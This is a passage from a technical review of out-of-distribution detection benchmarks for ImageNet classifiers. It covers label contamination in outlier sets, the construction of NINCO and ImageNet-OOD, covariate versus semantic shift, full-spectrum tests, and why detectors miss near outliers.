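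A detector can get below the floor only by rejecting images with known objects more often than it rejects ordinary ImageNet photographs. SCALE accepts 34.51% of all Places images, and 59.5% of Places images contain a known object. Even if every image SCALE accepts contains a known object, it accepts only 58% of such images (34.51/59.5) and rejects at least 42%, compared with 5% of ImageNet's test photographs. By the same reasoning, ASH-S rejects at least 53% of the Textures images that contain a known object.

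### What a figure below the floor means

The floor assumes that a detector accepts objects in the background as often as objects in the centre of the picture. This is doubtful because the threshold comes from ImageNet photographs, in which the labelled object is usually prominent, and a small plane in a large sky gives the classifier much less information.

The measurements by Bitterwolf and colleagues allow a rough check of the acceptance rate for contaminated images, because the FPR95 on a full sample is a weighted average of that rate and the rate for clean images. On Places, the rate for contaminated images is about 76% for Mahalanobis, calculated as (58.3 − 0.405 × 32.0)/0.595, and about 73% for MSP. These estimates ignore the few unclear images. If the rate were 75%, the floor on Places would be about 45% instead of 56.5%, still well above the results of ReAct, ASH-B and SCALE.

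Other combinations accepted far fewer of the images that show known classes. With a ViT first trained on captioned images, ViM had an FPR95 of 43.5% on the full Places sample and 26.1% on the cleaned one, so it accepted about 55% of the known-class images. With BiT, a large convolutional network, ViM's FPR95 on Textures was 5.5% before cleaning and 2.1% after, so it accepted only about 15% of the known-class images, which include honeycombs, spider webs and zebras. The 5.5% figure is low partly because the detector wrongly rejected most of these images.

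Such a rejection is a loss for an operator only if the classifier would have labelled the honeycomb correctly. If it would have called the honeycomb a doormat, the rejection was useful. FPR95 does not distinguish these cases, and the contamination survey does not report how often each occurs.

A further fall in FPR95 on Places can thus come from rejecting more true outliers or more images of hay, seashores and planes. ReAct, ASH-B and SCALE all score between 33% and 35% there, and their order is not reliable evidence of which is best at rejecting unfamiliar scenes. The iNaturalist results for ResNet-50 are easier to trust because the best one is still seven points above the floor.

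### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that building an outlier set that is both clean and difficult requires checking the images by hand, because an automatic filter would have to recognise the same outliers that the set is meant to test detectors on. They therefore made their own set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects).

1. They chose candidate classes and compared each with the ImageNet classes, using dictionary definitions, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia. They excluded a candidate if it fitted any of the keywords attached to an ImageNet class. The ImageNet class for orangutans, for example, lists both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the Latin name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan does not fit the Latin name but does fit the English word, so they could not use it as an outlier.

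2. They inspected every image in the remaining classes and removed it if an ImageNet object was even partly visible or if they were unsure. Since nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, a ViT's five top guesses appeared next to each image as a reminder.

3. They removed images in which the outlier itself was missing. Wildlife collections include many pictures of tracks and remains.

The result is 5,879 images in 64 classes. The authors did the checking themselves instead of hiring labellers, which let them look up difficult cases and apply the same rules throughout.

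NINCO also has limits. Its classes were picked for variety and difficulty, and, as the paper points out, there is no way to sample at random from everything a classifier might meet. At least 37 of the 64 classes are species from iNaturalist or a collection derived from it, so an average over classes is weighted towards wildlife. The ViT's guesses may also have drawn the checkers' attention to objects that this model recognises and away from ones it misses. The set is clean only with respect to ImageNet-1k, so it would have to be checked again for a classifier with other classes.

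Detectors rank differently on NINCO than on the older sets. For one ViT, the best detector changed from ViM to Mahalanobis, and relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth to second. Cleaner labels are probably part of the reason, but NINCO also contains different and harder classes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of contamination.

### Other repairs

A more direct repair is to keep the old sets and delete the images that show known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues released the 2,715 images that passed their inspection of the eleven sets. These images allow a before-and-after comparison, but they are only samples of the sets. The cleaned part of Places is too small to separate detectors that differ by a few points, and SUN has no cleaned part.

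OpenImage-O is larger, with 17,632 images. Human labellers judged each image to be an outlier, and the survey found known objects in only 4.9% of the images it sampled. *ImageNet-OOD* describes its own set as clean too, and built it to change the classes while changing the look of the images as little as possible.

Some replacement sets are no cleaner, such as ImageNet-O, where 20.2% of the sampled images contained known objects. ImageNet-O comes from ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 21,000 categories that includes the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The survey found between 20% and 53% contamination in every set drawn from it. One reason is that categories in the larger collection can contain ImageNet classes or fall within them, as rainbow lorikeet falls within the ImageNet class lorikeet. Other categories overlap without any formal link. "Police dog" is not listed as a breed or a group of breeds,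 but its pictures mostly show German shepherds, an ImageNet class.

OpenOOD v1.5 reduces contamination in its ImageNet tests by using NINCO and OpenImage-O instead of SUN and Places. However, the tests also include Textures and SSB-hard, a set of 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K categories. In the survey, 41.6% of the sampled SSB-hard images showed a known class.

The suite's near-outlier score is the average AUROC on SSB-hard and NINCO. If contaminated images score like ordinary ImageNet photographs, a perfect detector would reach 79.2% on SSB-hard and 100% on NINCO, for an average of 89.6%. The assumption is more plausible here than on Places, because ImageNet-21K pictures were also collected to show a particular object. The best near-outlier average that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 was 82.16%. Much of the gap between that and 100% may therefore be label error, and a future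 score above 90% would be impressive but also suspect.

### Visual overlap with ImageNet

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies whether detector rankings carry over to other datasets and vision-language models, but it also examines the same problem in the four outlier sets. It verifies that one Places photograph has a duplicate in ImageNet. The benchmark counts accepting this photograph as an error, even though the same picture is in the known-class collection. The paper also shows a SUN image with a close visual neighbour in ImageNet.

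A further comparison of the sets as a whole used maximum cosine similarity, which measures how closely an image's feature vector matches its best counterpart. The threshold was set so that 95% of ImageNet images pass. Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images labelled as outliers also passed, so this measure alone barely distinguishes the outlier sets from ImageNet.

These percentages measure similarity rather than contamination, and De la Jara and colleagues say that their probe does not estimate how common contamination is. Two photographs can be similar in composition, colour and subject without showing the same class. If the iNaturalist plants are part of the reported range, at least 93.7% of them passed the similarity threshold, while the hand count found known objects in 2.5%. One verified duplicate also does not show how many duplicates there are.

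De la Jara and colleagues cite the overlap as a reason for using OpenOOD v1.5, which they say avoids the older benchmark's known problems. That description is too favorable, because OpenOOD v1.5 includes SSB-hard.

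## New classes versus changes in how images look

Even with clean labels, a good score on the four outlier sets would not show whether a detector responds to new classes or to changes in how images look. Most ImageNet photographs show one prominent object, so the outlier images of plants, surfaces and wide scenery differ from them in framing and style as well as in class. A detector that responded only to framing could still get a high AUROC.

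Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, treat new-class shift and covariate shift as separate axes, and give Places as an example of a dataset that differs in both ways. To see where in a network each kind of change appears, they trained a small network on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded its strongest activations at each stage. Images from the other six CIFAR-10 classes produced almost the same early activations as known-class images, and differed only in later layers. Images of house numbers from a different dataset produced very different activations from the start, because early layers respond to edges and fine detail. By the later layers, their activations had become more like those of the known classes. A change of image source therefore affects a network's activations in ways that have little to do with class.

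### An outlier set from ImageNet's own source

To measure the reaction to new classes alone, researchers need outliers that look like ImageNet photographs. In 2023, William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky built such a set, *ImageNet-OOD*, with 31,807 images in 637 classes. All of them come from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as those of ImageNet-1K. Since pictures in ImageNet-21K often show ImageNet-1K classes, the three researchers removed doubtful categories in several steps:

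1. They removed the 1,000 known classes and every broader or narrower category in the WordNet dictionary. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes the known class "ice cream".

2. They removed all living things, because WordNet's links between them are unreliable. Pictures of "herbivore" include cattle, but WordNet does not connect the two words.

3. They removed categories that are new only on a narrow reading of the known classes. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and a cat is then an unusual animal rather than a clear outlier. They therefore widened each known class as far as its neighbours allowed before deciding what lay outside it.

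4. They compared the remaining categories with known classes by eye. Checking all 5,074 candidates against 1,000 classes would have taken over five million comparisons, so they compared only categories with the same direct parent in WordNet, such as "oven" and "microwave". That left 13,831 pairs. "Aqualung" was one of the casualties, since nearly all its pictures show scuba divers, a known class.

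Selecting the classes took 20 hours, and reviewing the images afterward took six. If one person did that review, each image got less than 0.7 seconds, too short to find small known objects in the background. Some contamination probably remains. ImageNet-1K has hundreds of animal classes, but this set has no animals or plants, so it cannot show how a detector handles an unfamiliar bird.

### Results on new classes

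Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, first with OpenImage-O as the outlier set and then with ImageNet-OOD. The table gives the average AUROC in percent and the difference from MSP in percentage points. Max-cosine is a variant of the maximum logit that uses only the direction of the feature vector.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | Gain over MSP | ImageNet-OOD | Gain over MSP |
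|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | – | 79.8 | – |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | +3.3 | 80.5 | +0.7 |
| Energy | 87.6 | +3.0 | 79.9 | +0.1 |
| Max-cosine | 85.8 | +1.2 | 80.7 | +0.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | +4.3 | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | +5.5 | 79.5 | −0.3 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | −1.9 | 63.4 | −16.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | −8.6 | 64.8 | −15.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | −8.6 | 59.3 | −20.5 |

ViM and ASH-B clearly beat the 2016 baseline on OpenImage-O, but no detector beats it by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD. ReAct does far worse in these tests than in its ResNet-50 results, probably because settings taken from the original paper do not suit all 13 networks.

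Leftover contamination cannot explain the lost gains. If a tenth of the ImageNet-OOD images showed known classes and scored like them, a 5.5-point gain would shrink only to about five points. A more serious objection is that the 637 classes are siblings of ImageNet classes, so they resemble the known classes in meaning as well as in appearance. The gains may disappear partly because the classes are harder to tell apart, and comparing the two sets does not show how much each cause contributes.

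The images on which detectors disagree suggest that some detectors respond to how an image looks. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky picked out the images that MSP scored high and ViM scored low, and many looked like textures. When they compared MSP with ASH-B in the same way, they found images of text. OpenImage-O has more such images than ImageNet-OOD. A detector that tends to reject texture-like images would also do better on the Textures dataset.

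Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different design, testing one ResNet-50 on each kind of change separately. For new classes, they used an easy and a hard group of ImageNet-21K categories. For changes in appearance, they used two standard collections of known-class images. ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as blur, noise and fog to ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Here the AUROC measures how well a score separates these images from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

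| Score | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | New classes, easy | New classes, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.63 | 80.53 | 80.16 | 75.01 |
| Maximum logit | 67.92 | 86.71 | 80.28 | 75.05 |
| Energy | 68.05 | 87.04 | 79.76 | 74.96 |

Replacing MSP with energy adds 3.4 points on corrupted images and 6.5 on renditions, but nothing on new classes. The hard group is the SSB-hard set, which is contaminated. Contamination would shrink a gain but not eliminate it, so it doesn't explain the lack of one.

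### Three probes of what the scores react to

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also tried to compare the two kinds of change at equal strength. To measure similarity without depending on ImageNet classes, they used a network trained without labels on PASS, a separate collection of photographs, and measured each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet neighbour. They divided the images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance and computed each group's AUROC against ordinary ImageNet photographs.

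At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct flagged renditions of known classes more readily than photographs of new ones. To test the difference, the researchers fitted a straight line to each dataset's results and compared the intercepts, the AUROC that each line predicts at distance zero. For energy, the 95% intervals were 0.850 to 0.874 for ImageNet-R and 0.755 to 0.779 for ImageNet-OOD. The intervals were also separate for ViM and ReAct but overlapped for MSP. The test depends on the PASS network measuring the distance between a cartoon and a photograph without bias. However, such a bias would affect every detector alike, so it would not easily explain why MSP behaves differently from the others.

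The second probe uses a single ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. The classifier labels it correctly with almost 100% confidence, and all the detection scores rank it above 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. After zooming in on the bird, the label is still correct and the confidence is 98%. The MSP score still ranks the photograph above 95.3% of those images, but the energy score now ranks it above only 83.7%, ViM 61.6% and ReAct 61.4%. One picture is weak evidence about averages, but it gives a simple example of the error, in which a change that doesn't matter to the classifier greatly changes a detector's score.

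The third probe uses untrained networks with random weights. Such a network has no known classes, so a detector applied to it should perform at chance on everything. With five random versions of ResNet-50, the detectors did perform at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they consistently scored heavily blurred ImageNet images as outliers and heavily noisy ones as more familiar than the originals. A random DenseNet and a random Wide ResNet gave much the same result, except that ViM passed the check on DenseNet. Blur and noise evidently change the activations even without training. Part of an AUROC can therefore come from image statistics alone, although this does not prove that a trained network's score works the same way.

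### Full-spectrum detection

The usual benchmark never penalises a detector for reacting to appearance, because all its known-class images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) added covariate-shifted images of known classes, which the detector must accept along with the ordinary ones while still rejecting new classes. They argue that the older practice of leaving such images out, or counting them as outliers, contradicts machine learning's main aim of generalising beyond the training data. In one of their three benchmarks, on COVID-19, the training X-rays come from a single regional image bank, X-rays from two other sources count as known, and bone X-rays and CT scans count as outliers.

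Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to ImageNet. Their full-spectrum test keeps the outliers from OpenOOD v1.5 and adds three collections to the known-class images: 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newer sample of photographs of the same 1,000 classes. The results below are AUROC scores for a ResNet-50. GradNorm scores an image by the size of the gradients it produces in the network, and SHE scores it by how well its features match a stored pattern for the predicted class.

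| Detector | Near outliers, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far outliers, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 90.25 | 83.49 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 90.92 | 83.04 |

Most detectors in the suite lost more than ten points on near outliers, and the averages understate how badly they do on the added shifted images. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, so shifted images make up 50,000 of the 95,000 on the known-class side. MSP averaged 60.79% over this pool, which implies an AUROC of about 47% on the shifted images alone. At that level, it does roughly no better than chance at telling a blurred or painted known object from a photograph of a near outlier. Direct comparisons in *ImageNet-OOD* gave similar results. With ImageNet-R as the only known-class images, MSP had an AUROC of 48.0% against new classes and ViM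 had 35.9%. With pencil-style sketches of the known classes, ViM fell to 31.8%, so it scored a new object as more familiar than a sketch of a known one about two times in three.

The table also shows that not every newer detector reacts to changes in appearance more strongly than MSP, though Energy, ViM and ReAct may well do so. MSP's score falls more than those of GradNorm and SHE in both groups, and MSP drops from first to last on near outliers. According to *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), ASH-S does best on the full-spectrum ImageNet test among detectors that alter activations. Zhang and colleagues report the smallest loss for MOS, which fell from 72.85% to 66.17% but was among the weaker detectors on the standard test.

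Newer networks have the same problem. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, tested ten detectors on a vision transformer and on DINOv2, a large model trained without labels. On the transformer, the energy score's average over five outlier sets fell from 81.98% in the standard test to 67.50% in the full-spectrum test. On SSB-hard, eight of the ten detectors scored between 47% and 53%, about chance level.

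The paper's own detector, OCO, divides an image's features into six parts, classifies each part, and checks whether that combination of classes also occurred in training. For example, a dog with grass is a familiar combination, but a penguin with a camel is not. OCO had the best average in both tests, but its average also fell, from 87.75% to 77.40% with DINOv2. The best result in this comparison is still below what MSP, introduced a decade earlier, reaches on far outliers without blurred images or drawings.

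The four older outlier sets can also serve in such a test. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) pairs them with known-class photographs from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from odd angles and in unusual places.

### Correct predictions thrown away

When a deployed detector reacts to changes in how images look, the operator loses correct answers. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD images, then counted how many correctly classified images it also rejected.

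| Detector | Correct predictions rejected, ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

Suppose a roadside camera takes 1,000 photographs in fog that the classifier would label correctly, and that they behave like the images in ImageNet-C. If the thresholds for MSP and ViM were set to stop the same share of new objects in clear weather, MSP would discard 536 of these photographs and ViM 853. On ordinary photographs the two differ by only 4.2 points. An operator who chose ViM for its lead on OpenImage-O would discover this on the first foggy day, when cars and traffic lights filled the queue for human review. The operator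 would probably then loosen the threshold, which would let more new objects through.

### When an alarm on any shift is useful

Some users want to know when conditions have changed. Wang and colleagues describe a vehicle that learned to recognise cars by day. It needs a warning when it first meets a bicycle, which is a new class, and also when it drives at night, because its accuracy on familiar classes may drop. Tests by Zhang and colleagues show such a drop, with the ResNet-50's accuracy falling from 76.18% to 54.35% once the shifted images are added. The classifier would have got many of the shifted images that a detector rejects wrong, but full-spectrum AUROC counts all those rejections as mistakes. The share of correct predictions that the detector rejects is a fairer measure of the harm.

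Several recent papers count changes of appearance as outliers. In one of their experiments, Liang and colleagues use ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong) as images the detector should reject. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) aims to flag new classes and covariate shift with the same detector. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tunes detectors on new classes, tests them on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, and presents a strong reaction to these images as proof that the method transfers. In the full-spectrum test, the same reaction lowers a detector's score. A claim that a detector handles "distribution shift" therefore means little unless the paper states which images the detector should accept.

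With a single score, these users also cannot tell what has changed when the value is low. A new kind of vehicle on the road requires a new class and fresh training data, while nightfall requires better lighting or lower speed. Separate alarms for the two causes would be more useful than a combined one.

Wang and colleagues propose outlier-aware accuracy, a metric that avoids the dispute. It counts an image as handled correctly if the system accepts it and labels it correctly, or rejects it when the label would have been wrong. On an ordinarily trained network, the accuracy averaged over all thresholds was 0.661 for MSP, 0.655 for energy, and 0.641 for energy with ReAct. The differences are small, but the newer scores again show no advantage. *ImageNet-OOD* likewise found MSP ahead when the goal was to reject misclassified images.

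### Ways to reduce the conflict

Part of the conflict comes from the classifier, so changing its training can help. AugMix trains on blends of randomly distorted copies of each photograph. In Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum tests, it raised AUROC on near outliers from 61.21% to 69.66% for SHE and from 60.79% to 63.14% for MSP. Accuracy on known-class images also rose, from 54.35% to 57.46%. The effect on far outliers was mixed, with SHE unchanged and GradNorm two points worse. Augmentation takes little extra compute and needs no outlier images for training, so it is a sensible first step, but it recovers only part of the loss.

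Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, use the unlabelled images that a deployed system collects. This stream mixes ordinary known-class images, covariate-shifted ones and new classes, and nobody has sorted them. Their method, SCONE, builds on an earlier one called WOODS. With E as the energy score, high for known classes, training solves the following problem:

- Make E negative for as many of the unlabelled images as possible.
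- Keep E above a margin m for all but a small share of the labelled known-class images.
- Keep the classification error on the labelled images below a set limit.

WOODS sets m to zero. The boundary between accepted and rejected images then settles close to the labelled images, because that puts the most unlabelled images on the outlier side. Blurred cars end up on that side along with objects from new classes. Training also lowers all the logits for blurred cars, so the classifier gets worse at naming them. SCONE sets m above zero, which raises the logits of labelled images. A blurred car has features close to those of a sharp one, so its correct logit rises too.

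On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SCONE reached 84.69% accuracy, compared with 52.76% for WOODS. In a smaller demonstration with handwritten digits, 30% of the unlabelled images were corrupted digits and 40% were pictures of clothing. SCONE raised accuracy on corrupted digits from 88.10% to 96.51% and lowered FPR95 on clothing from 0.194% to 0.017%. Accuracy on clean digits barely changed.

These are small images, and the method relies on shifted images lying close to ordinary ones of the same class in the network's features, which is more plausible for fog than for a tattoo of a dog. The unlabelled stream must also contain the kinds of shift and the new classes that the system will encounter later. An operator who retrains every month can come close to meeting this second condition, but the method offers less protection against a shift or class that appears for the first time.

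Yang, Zhou and Liu tried to remove the effect of appearance from the score itself. Their score, SEM, is log p(x) − log p(xₙ), where x is features from the top of the network and xₙ is simple statistics of its first layer, which mostly reflect style. If class and style vary independently, the subtraction leaves only the part that depends on class. That independence assumption looks fragile. Wang and colleagues ran SEM on an ordinarily trained network with CIFAR images, using new classes from the same family of datasets as outliers. Its AUROC was between 40% and 44%, worse than guessing, in three tests where MSP exceeded 90%. The original method also fine-tunes the network, which may account for some of the gap.

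A detector can instead adapt while it runs. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* that fog affects everything in front of a camera, whether its class is known or new. They applied each of 15 corruptions at full strength to both ImageNet photographs and the outliers, which came from the four usual sets and ImageNet-O, so detectors could not tell the two groups apart by noticing the corruption. Detectors that depend on stored training statistics, such as Mahalanobis, ViM and nearest neighbours, dropped to an AUROC of about 50%.

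The detector DART keeps two running averages of recent image features, one for images classified as known and one for those classified as outliers. It uses MSP for the initial classification, then scores each image by its relative distance to the two averages. Both averages update as image conditions change, so the comparison stays useful. In its developers' tests, DART beat the other detectors by at least 9 points of AUROC on the corrupted images and 5 on clean ones. In the main tests, however, half of every batch consisted of outliers. If only one image in a hundred were an outlier, many batches would contain hardly any, leaving little data to update the outlier average.

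## Outliers that resemble the training classes

Even a detector unaffected by fog or drawing style would have to separate a fur seal from a sea lion. The two animals differ in small details, and training on sea lions but not on fur seals does little to make a classifier learn them.

### Near and far results for the same detectors

Zhang and colleagues scored each detector on two near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, and on three far sets, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The table gives each detector's AUROC in percent for one ResNet-50 and its gain over MSP in percentage points.

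| Detector | Near | Gain over MSP | Far | Gain over MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | – | 85.23 | – |
| Maximum logit | 76.46 | +0.44 | 89.57 | +4.34 |
| Energy | 75.89 | −0.13 | 89.47 | +4.24 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.99 | +0.97 | 86.38 | +1.15 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | +1.36 | 93.67 | +8.44 |
| ASH | 78.17 | +2.15 | 95.74 | +10.51 |
| ViM | 72.08 | −3.94 | 92.68 | +7.45 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.10 | −4.92 | 90.18 | +4.95 |

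The comparison includes 18 post-hoc detectors besides MSP. Fourteen of them beat MSP on far outliers, but only six do on near ones. One of the six is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single adjustable constant before the softmax. It reaches 77.14% on near outliers, and its gain over MSP is about half of ASH's. Training the network on AugMix's distorted photographs helped more than any of these detectors did, raising ASH from 78.17% to 82.16% on near outliers.

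Part of the gap between near and far sets on ImageNet exists by definition, because Zhang and colleagues sorted those sets by how hard they were to detect. They grouped the sets for their small-image tests by content, so those tests can help check whether resemblance itself makes detection harder. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the near sets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. MSP scored 80.27% on the near sets and 77.76% on the far ones. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets were harder, but only by 2.7 points. Resemblance to the training classes does not always make an outlier harder to detect, and the nine-point gap for MSP on ImageNet is weak evidence of such an effect.

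The grouping is a weaker explanation for why ViM and nearest neighbours beat MSP on the far sets and lose to it on the near ones. SSB-hard uses categories chosen by their distance from ImageNet classes in the WordNet dictionary, and Bitterwolf and colleagues picked NINCO's classes by hand. The newer detectors also lost their lead on ImageNet-OOD, whose classes were selected without detector scores. Known-class objects in SSB-hard also lower the near average, but they lower it for every detector.

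Since then, the clearest improvement has come from better classifiers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran four logit-based scores on 14 classifiers, with ImageNet-OOD as one of the outlier sets. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP on a ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 77.4%. The best combination, the maximum logit on the largest DINOv2 model, had 44.8%, so it still accepted nearly half of the outliers. Tests by Noda and colleagues in 2025 and Dai and colleagues in 2026 also showed that near-outlier detection is far from solved.

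### NINCO class by class

An average over an outlier set can hide which outliers a detector accepts. Bitterwolf and colleagues report the share of images accepted at the FPR95 threshold for each of NINCO's 64 classes. Their best combination of detector and model was the Mahalanobis detector on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet. It accepted an average of 27.5% of the images in a class. The table gives the percentage accepted for some of the classes, using the same transformer.

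| Outlier class | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 100.0 | 98.9 | 97.8 |
| Cat-faced spider | 90.0 | 96.0 | 91.0 |
| Donut | 81.0 | 79.0 | 84.0 |
| Marbled newt | 90.0 | 94.0 | 82.0 |
| High heels | 46.5 | 35.4 | 79.8 |
| Chicken quesadilla | 86.0 | 95.0 | 73.0 |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 67.2 | 47.8 | 68.7 |
| Windsor chair | 97.2 | 40.8 | 15.5 |
| Redbreast sunfish | 76.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
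| Mexican lime cactus | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 64 classes | 51.9 | 37.8 | 27.5 |

The Mahalanobis detector accepted 89 of the 91 fur seal images as in-distribution. Classifiers often label fur seals as sea lions, and they usually mislabel the cat-faced spider as a barn spider, another ImageNet class. Many people would make both mistakes. The detector also accepted most images of donuts, quesadillas and bolognese, which few people would confuse with bagels, burritos and carbonara.

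The detector accepted more than half of the images in 17 of the 64 classes, which account for about 70% of its average acceptance rate. It rejected every image of several plants, including the Mexican lime cactus, the sweet pea and the California pitcher plant. The iNaturalist set in the usual benchmark consists entirely of plants, so it tests a kind of outlier that this detector handles well.

Replacing MSP with the maximum logit cuts the average share of outliers accepted from 51.9% to 37.8%, but Bitterwolf and colleagues observe that it brings no advantage on hard classes. The class results support this if hard classes are defined as the 17 that a third detector, Mahalanobis, mostly misses. On those classes, the average falls only from 78.6% to 75.5%, and the maximum logit does worse than MSP on five of them. On the other 47 classes, the average falls from about 42% to 24%, which accounts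 for about 94% of the total gain.

The result depends on how one defines a hard class. Windsor chairs are among the hardest for MSP, and the maximum logit accepts less than half as many of them. On the 19 classes where MSP accepts at least three quarters of the images, the maximum logit improves on MSP by about 13 points, nearly as much as on the rest. Some of this improvement is expected, because classes picked for MSP's worst results leave the most room for another score to do better. Still, the maximum logit does help with some classes that MSP misses.

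### Why a classifier can miss a new class

Li and colleagues argue that such failures follow from what a classifier learns, so a better scoring formula cannot remove them. The training objective rewards a network only for telling its own classes apart. To separate cars from trucks, a network needs features for the shapes that distinguish them, but it does not need features that show whether the object is a vehicle at all. If a dog happens to match some of the truck features, the network may label it a truck with high confidence. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks and found that its confidence on dogs covered the same range as on trucks.

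Feature distance has the same weakness. In another experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to separate planes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When Li and colleagues tested it on images of dogs, the features of the dog images overlapped almost entirely with those of the cat images. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

In other cases the features do contain the difference, but the detector cannot identify which ones matter. To measure this, Li and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers and computed the main directions in which the features of known-class images and outliers vary. They then kept only as many of these directions as gave the Mahalanobis detector its best result, which raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. An operator could not do the same, because choosing the directions requires examples of the outliers. The directions that worked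 best for ImageNet-OOD also made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

Logit-based scores have another problem, because a low top probability means only that no known label is clearly more likely than the others. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs have a low top probability because they show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues used logit-based scores to separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60%.

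Uncertainty measures how unclear the choice of label is, and feature distance measures how unusual the features are, but an operator wants to know how likely it is that an image x shows a new class. By Bayes' rule, the odds of this are proportional to p(x | outlier) / p(x | known). The training data contain information about p(x | known) but none about p(x | outlier).

For the same reason, a perfect model of the known classes would not be a perfect detector. In an example from the paper, the data are single numbers. Known values follow a bell curve centred on 0, outliers follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the known values exactly treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although nearly all values around −2 come from the known classes. Its AUROC is 85.5%. A model centred far to the left fits the known values badly but reaches 92.1%, because it ranks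 lower values as more familiar. Only someone who knew where the outliers lay would choose this model.

### Repairs that do not remove the problem

Li and colleagues also tested several popular remedies. Combining features with logits, as ViM does, helped on Textures but gave no consistent advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Another remedy averages the predictions of many plausible networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign that they lack knowledge. But with enough training data from the known classes, the plausible networks come to agree with one another, so their disagreement no longer reveals new classes.

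A classifier can be trained with an extra "other" class for images that belong to none of its main classes. This works only if the training examples of "other" resemble the outliers the classifier later encounters. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

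Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than ten points in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. An operator who expects bad weather more often than unfamiliar objects could therefore see more errors with outlier exposure than without it.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument shows that these detectors offer no guarantee, but not how often they fail. The examples with two or three classes probably exaggerate the problem, because a network that only separates planes, cats and trucks can ignore almost everything about a dog. An ImageNet classifier must keep far more detail to separate 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds. A score that doesn't directly measure whether an image is out-of-distribution can also be useful if it usually separates outliers from in-distribution images. On far outliers, ASH does this well enough to reach an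 AUROC above 95%.

To estimate the best performance a feature-based detector could reach, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet features from outlier features, using labeled examples of both. They treat its error as unavoidable for any such detector. For the largest DINOv2 model on ImageNet-OOD, this error was a little over 5% of AUROC. The best real detector did much worse, but much of the difference disappeared once the Mahalanobis detector used the right feature directions. A strong model's features therefore contain most of the information needed to detect outliers, and the larger problem is finding it without examples of the outliers.

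Even the 5% may not be a hard limit. A linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find, and earlier layers of the network may retain details that the last layer discards. Some of the error may also come from the labels. If a tenth of the ImageNet-OOD images contained known classes, the highest achievable AUROC would fall to about 95%.

One of the paper's main examples of confident mistakes has a similar weakness. Many pictures in the "striped" category of Textures show zebras, as Bitterwolf and colleagues noted, so high confidence in them may be correct. Li and colleagues take this category as evidence that classifiers are overconfident on new classes, because all the logit-based scores did about as badly as chance on it.

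### What wider training adds

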